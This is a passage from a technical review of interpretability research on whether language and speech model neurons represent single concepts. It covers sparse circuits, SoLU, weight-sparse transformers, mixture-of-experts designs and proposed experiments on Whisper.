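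With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons (less than 0.05%) gave nearly perfect results on both measures. The number of different neurons may be even smaller, because the researchers counted a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. SAE features from the same model did not give clearly smaller circuits. Experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they treated the output of the MLP block as the "neurons". The model computes this output from the neurons' activations and adds it to the residual stream, and like the residual stream, it has no privileged basis. Using the neurons' activations themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller, even with integrated gradients. The comparison in Qwen2-Audio has the same weakness.

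Arora and colleagues also studied questions that require identifying the state a city is in and then naming that state's capital. They found small sets of neurons that represent intermediate steps such as the state, and steering these neurons changed the model's answer.

### Few neurons do not have to mean single concepts

A sparse circuit needs few neurons, but those neurons aren't necessarily monosemantic, because each may have more than one meaning. Suppose one of the 200 neurons responds to plural nouns, Korean text and legal citations. The test sentences contain no Korean or citations, so the neuron acts as a plural detector on them. It can be essential to the circuit even though the test would not show its other meanings.

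A model can also have monosemantic neurons but no small circuit that is faithful. This would happen if 5,000 neurons each responded only to plural nouns and contributed equally.

The results of Arora and colleagues are compatible with the low ratings that Bricken and colleagues gave to neurons, because Bricken and colleagues asked what a neuron responds to across all kinds of text, while Arora and colleagues asked which neurons matter on one kind of sentence. Context often determines which of a neuron's meanings applies, so a researcher can follow a computation through polysemantic neurons as long as the labels fit the sentence being studied. A label based on a neuron's strongest activations elsewhere could be misleading.

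Comparing circuits for unrelated tasks would test whether neurons are monosemantic. Two random sets of 200 neurons from this model would share an average of 0.09 neurons. If the circuits for verb agreement and addition shared 50 neurons, for example, those neurons would either have several meanings or do something very general. Researchers could then switch off the agreement circuit and check whether anything other than grammar got worse.

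The method should also suit speech models, because it needs only pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as recordings of "white lice" and "white rice" by the same speaker. If a small circuit of MLP neurons in Whisper's encoder separated the two, that would show that the network distinguishes "l" from "r" with few neurons. Researchers would still have to test each of those neurons on other speech to find out whether it stands for one sound.

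## Networks trained to have single-concept neurons

If a network's architecture and training determine whether its neurons mix concepts, changing either should produce more single-concept neurons. Researchers have tried this in toy networks and in language models with up to 50 billion parameters.

### Toy networks with the same loss and different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained networks to reconstruct the values of 512 features from 64 numbers. About eight features were present at a time, and a fixed random matrix compressed all 512 values into the 64 numbers. Each network had one layer of neurons, usually 1,024.

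The researchers knew every feature, so they could measure monosemanticity directly. They presented one feature at a time and divided each neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations on all 512 features. A neuron counted as monosemantic if the result was above 0.999. A neuron with an activation of 1 on its main feature, 0.01 on ten others and 0 on the rest would score $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$, too low to count as monosemantic.

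The test is strict, but it doesn't cover combinations of features. If a neuron has a bias of −0.3 and two unrelated features each add 0.2 to its sum, neither feature activates the neuron alone, but the two together do.

Networks trained at different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and five had two. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which cancel weak interference from other features, while the most polysemantic neurons had positive biases.

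This suggested starting every bias at about −1. With such biases, no neuron is active at first and training stalls, so the researchers slowly shrank the biases towards zero until neurons began to activate. They stopped shrinking them for the second half of training. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with about the same loss as before. About 65 neurons, close to the number of inputs, stayed polysemantic and mainly adjusted the network's confidence in its output.

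Adding neurons also increased the number of monosemantic ones, even after there were more neurons than features and extra neurons barely reduced the loss. The negative biases slightly raised the loss in layers with 256 to 512 neurons and slightly lowered it in larger layers. This fits the theory that separating features increases the loss only when neurons are scarce.

Larger layers, however, need more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce it by removing connections at random before training, but the loss rose so much that fully connected layers performed better for the same computation. Monosemantic neurons also began to disappear when about 16 features were present at once, and almost none remained at 128. On the harder task of computing absolute values, negative biases worked reliably only with a high learning rate or slower shrinking.

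### A nonlinearity that makes neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinearity in full language models. GELU, the usual choice, treats each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes a neuron's activation depend on the rest of the layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(z)_i = z_i \cdot \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The fraction is each neuron's share of a fixed total, so a neuron with a large sum suppresses the others. A feature that relies on one neuron keeps most of its strength, while a feature spread over several neurons loses most of it.

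SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but models using it performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation (LayerNorm) after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the activations and divides the result by their standard deviation. With this addition, SoLU models performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger, and training took less than 1% longer.

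Raters compared the two kinds of model at five sizes, examining 60 random neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron's top-activating examples and called the neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

| Model size | Ordinary model | SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
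| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gain of 25 percentage points recurred at several model sizes, so it is unlikely to be chance. The nine-point gain in the largest model is much less certain, because with 60 neurons per group the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 17 points. The researchers suggest that larger models may have neurons for more sophisticated concepts, which a rater can't identify in two minutes. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the two kinds of model, so SoLU may not account for the whole gain.

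### Features hidden by the normalisation

The added LayerNorm may undo part of what SoLU does. The table shows two signals passing through a layer of eight neurons. Before SoLU, both have a length of 4, measured as the square root of the sum of squares.

| Sums before SoLU | Activations after SoLU | Length after SoLU | Length after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron at 4, seven at 0 | 3.55 and seven zeros | 3.55 | 2.83 |
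| Four neurons at 2, four at 0 | 0.44 four times and four zeros | 0.88 | 2.83 |

SoLU leaves the spread-out signal a quarter as strong as the concentrated one, but LayerNorm then makes them equally strong again. Features that don't align with neurons can therefore pass through as small activations, which someone looking for strong activations would overlook.

Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit this pattern. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. He did not sort them blind, but he considered the difference too striking to be due to bias.

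This matters for the 60% figure because the raters saw activations from before LayerNorm, while the rest of the model receives the values after it, so the neurons may look cleaner to a researcher than they are in the model's computation. The researchers later became more pessimistic about their measure, because top-activating examples are a particularly poor guide when the architecture favours clean strong activations.

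The experiment still gives some evidence for superposition. Performance fell when the network had difficulty spreading features across neurons and recovered when LayerNorm made this possible again. However, LayerNorm was originally added to make training easier, which may also have helped performance.

### Transformers with almost no connections

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the weights instead of the activations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many neurons or coordinates uses up scarce connections.

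The method works as follows:

1. Start with a normal network in which every weight can be nonzero.
2. After each training update, keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A weight set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough.
3. Lower the number of weights kept, usually over the first half of training, until it reaches the target.
4. Leave each neuron at least four nonzero weights where possible, so that fewer neurons stop working altogether.

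The models also keep only the largest quarter of activations at various points. Their connections are ones that proved useful during training, unlike the random connections in the toy networks.

To see whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they held each part outside it at that part's average activation. They measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its parts.

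Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. When a task's circuit was removed and the rest of the model was left intact, performance on that task was severely damaged. But part of the reduction in size follows from having fewer weights. In a dense network, ten neurons reading from ten coordinates have 100 edges. If each neuron reads from only two coordinates, there are 20 edges, but the number of neurons and the number of concepts each represents have not changed.

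The circuit for closing strings gives more direct evidence about neurons. One MLP neuron is active on both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones, so it represents one property with two values. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. These two neurons and the two attention channels involved have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 could serve other purposes, so the circuit doesn't show that the neurons are used only for closing strings.

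Gao and colleagues also checked parts of this circuit on ordinary code. Some, but not all, were monosemantic there too. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several parts that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful even to a sparse network, or that their models, with widths in the thousands, are still too narrow.

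A second circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The strength of one residual coordinate represents the nesting depth. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, even in dense models of similar ability. As with the curve detectors, different activation levels reflect degrees of a single concept.

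### What weight sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and when nonzero weights are scattered, most of each block is zeros. Gao and colleagues expect such models will never match the efficiency of dense ones.

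In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights reduced both circuit size and loss. This agrees with the toy networks, where adding neurons also let each one come closer to standing for a single concept. But the researchers have not been able to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

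They have also tried using a sparse model to study an existing dense one. They trained "bridges", small networks that translate activations between the two models at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. This result is preliminary and comes from a four-layer model, but the method could let researchers study a useful network without replacing it with a much less efficient one.

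### Looking at single weights

In a July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether single weights in such models have a role that a person can describe. They removed one MLP weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote rules for when each weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

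To pass, a rule had to apply to at most half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule did not apply had to recover no more than 25%. For each weight, the researchers tested the best of about 100 rules on new text, first once and then on ten separate samples.

| Model | Weights that pass one test | Weights that pass reliably on ten samples |
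|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract reports 12% to 31%, which matches neither column. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the percentages. The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Even in that comparison, removing a single weight from the dense model usually has a tiny effect, which makes the weight's role harder to detect and possibly also less clear.

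One neuron in the Python model responds mainly to numbers. Its nine incoming weights have separate rules, including ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. "Number" is a reasonable name for the neuron, but the network builds that concept from narrower ones. In a speech model, a neuron for "plosive" might similarly combine weights for "p", "t" and "k".

These results are about weights rather than neurons. The rules also describe only nearby words, so they miss roles that depend on meaning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite a 2026 post in which Drori, who trained the story models, argues that circuits in weight-sparse models may be interpretable yet unfaithful to how the models work.

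### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model divides an MLP block into many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each input. The model can have many more neurons without using them all each time, which addresses the problem of extra computation that Jermyn and colleagues ran into. Features that rarely occur together can also go to different experts, which reduces the need for them to share neurons. Gao and colleagues consider mixture-of-experts a promising addition to weight sparsity.

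A recent design removes the nonlinearity from the experts, so only the router switches their linear neurons on and off. Language models built this way predicted text better than ordinary transformers given the same amount of computation. In a small case study, the active parts formed groups related in meaning and affected the model's recall of facts. The improved performance is encouraging, but these results don't show how many of the neurons each represent a single concept.

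Removing the nonlinearity also changes which units we can expect to be meaningful. If a router switches each neuron separately, it singles out that neuron much as a nonlinearity would. If it switches a group of linear neurons together, the neurons within the group have no privileged basis, like residual-stream coordinates.

### Whether monosemanticity helps or harms performance

In 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed that reducing monosemanticity improves a model's performance. According to Yan and colleagues, who argue the opposite, the proposal drew on a comparison of Pythia models of different sizes. The comparison used an indirect measure, a neuron's bias multiplied by the length of its list of incoming weights. If $n$ features that never occur together share a neuron in a simple geometric model, the product should be

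$$\frac{\cos(2\pi/n)}{\cos(2\pi/n) - 1}$$

This is 0 for four features, −1 for six and about −2.4 for eight, so a more negative product suggests more features.

Yan and colleagues found no consistent relationship between this measure and model size. Pythia-410M appears more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, as the proposal would predict, but Pythia-1B appears less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B, and two larger GPT-2 models appear more monosemantic than GPT-2 medium.

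The measure is doubtful. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, the monosemantic neurons had negative biases and the most polysemantic ones had positive biases, so the product would rank them in the wrong order.

To support their view, Yan and colleagues used preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. They added a decorrelation penalty, which makes the model's activations on different inputs less alike. They then used GPT-3.5 to evaluate the answers on three tests: avoiding toxic text, reframing negative thoughts, and not simply agreeing with the user.

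| Model | Preference training alone | With decorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.0 / 45.6 / 11.1 | 56.0 / 53.3 / 22.2 |
| Llama-2-7B chat | 30.0 / 69.5 / 68.0 | 43.0 / 75.8 / 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 56.0 / 78.3 / 13.3 | 57.0 / 84.2 / 17.8 |

The scores improved in all nine cases, by 1 to 13 points. But decorrelation is a poor measure of monosemanticity because rotating the activations doesn't change it. Two perpendicular features are equally uncorrelated whether each has its own neuron or both are spread over the same two neurons.

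The better scores therefore show that more varied activations can help preference training, not that single-concept neurons do. Neither side's evidence settles the dispute. The experiments that changed how neurons form suggest that the answer depends on whether a network has enough neurons for its features. Toy networks with a neuron for every feature performed no worse when the features were separated, while SoLU without LayerNorm made language models perform like much smaller ones.

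### The missing experiment in audio

Researchers do not appear to have run a comparable experiment in audio, changing a speech, music or sound model to give it more single-concept neurons and measuring both the benefits and the drawbacks. In comparisons of supervised and self-supervised audio models, the training task differs, so the models learn different things as well as arranging them differently.

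A useful test would train two speech recognisers with the same data and architecture, apart from one change such as SoLU or sparse weights. Whisper tiny is small enough to be a sensible starting point. The researchers would need to do the following:

- Compare word error rates at equal computation, and compare neurons at equal error rates, so that a weaker model doesn't look cleaner simply because it has learned fewer concepts.
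- Judge the neurons by blind listening across the whole range of activation, with random directions as a control.
- Measure activations in the form that later layers receive them, and check whether features have moved into weak activations or other parts of the model.
- Repeat the training from several random starts.

Pairs of recordings such as "bat" and "mat" could serve the same purpose as the two-answer Python tasks. Training wider or sparser models could also help explain the Whisper neuron labelled "b/d". If such a model had separate neurons for "b" and "d" and recognised speech equally well, that would suggest that the original neuron combined two concepts. If neurons kept responding to both sounds however wide or sparse the model was, they would more likely be responding to a phonetic property that the sounds share.
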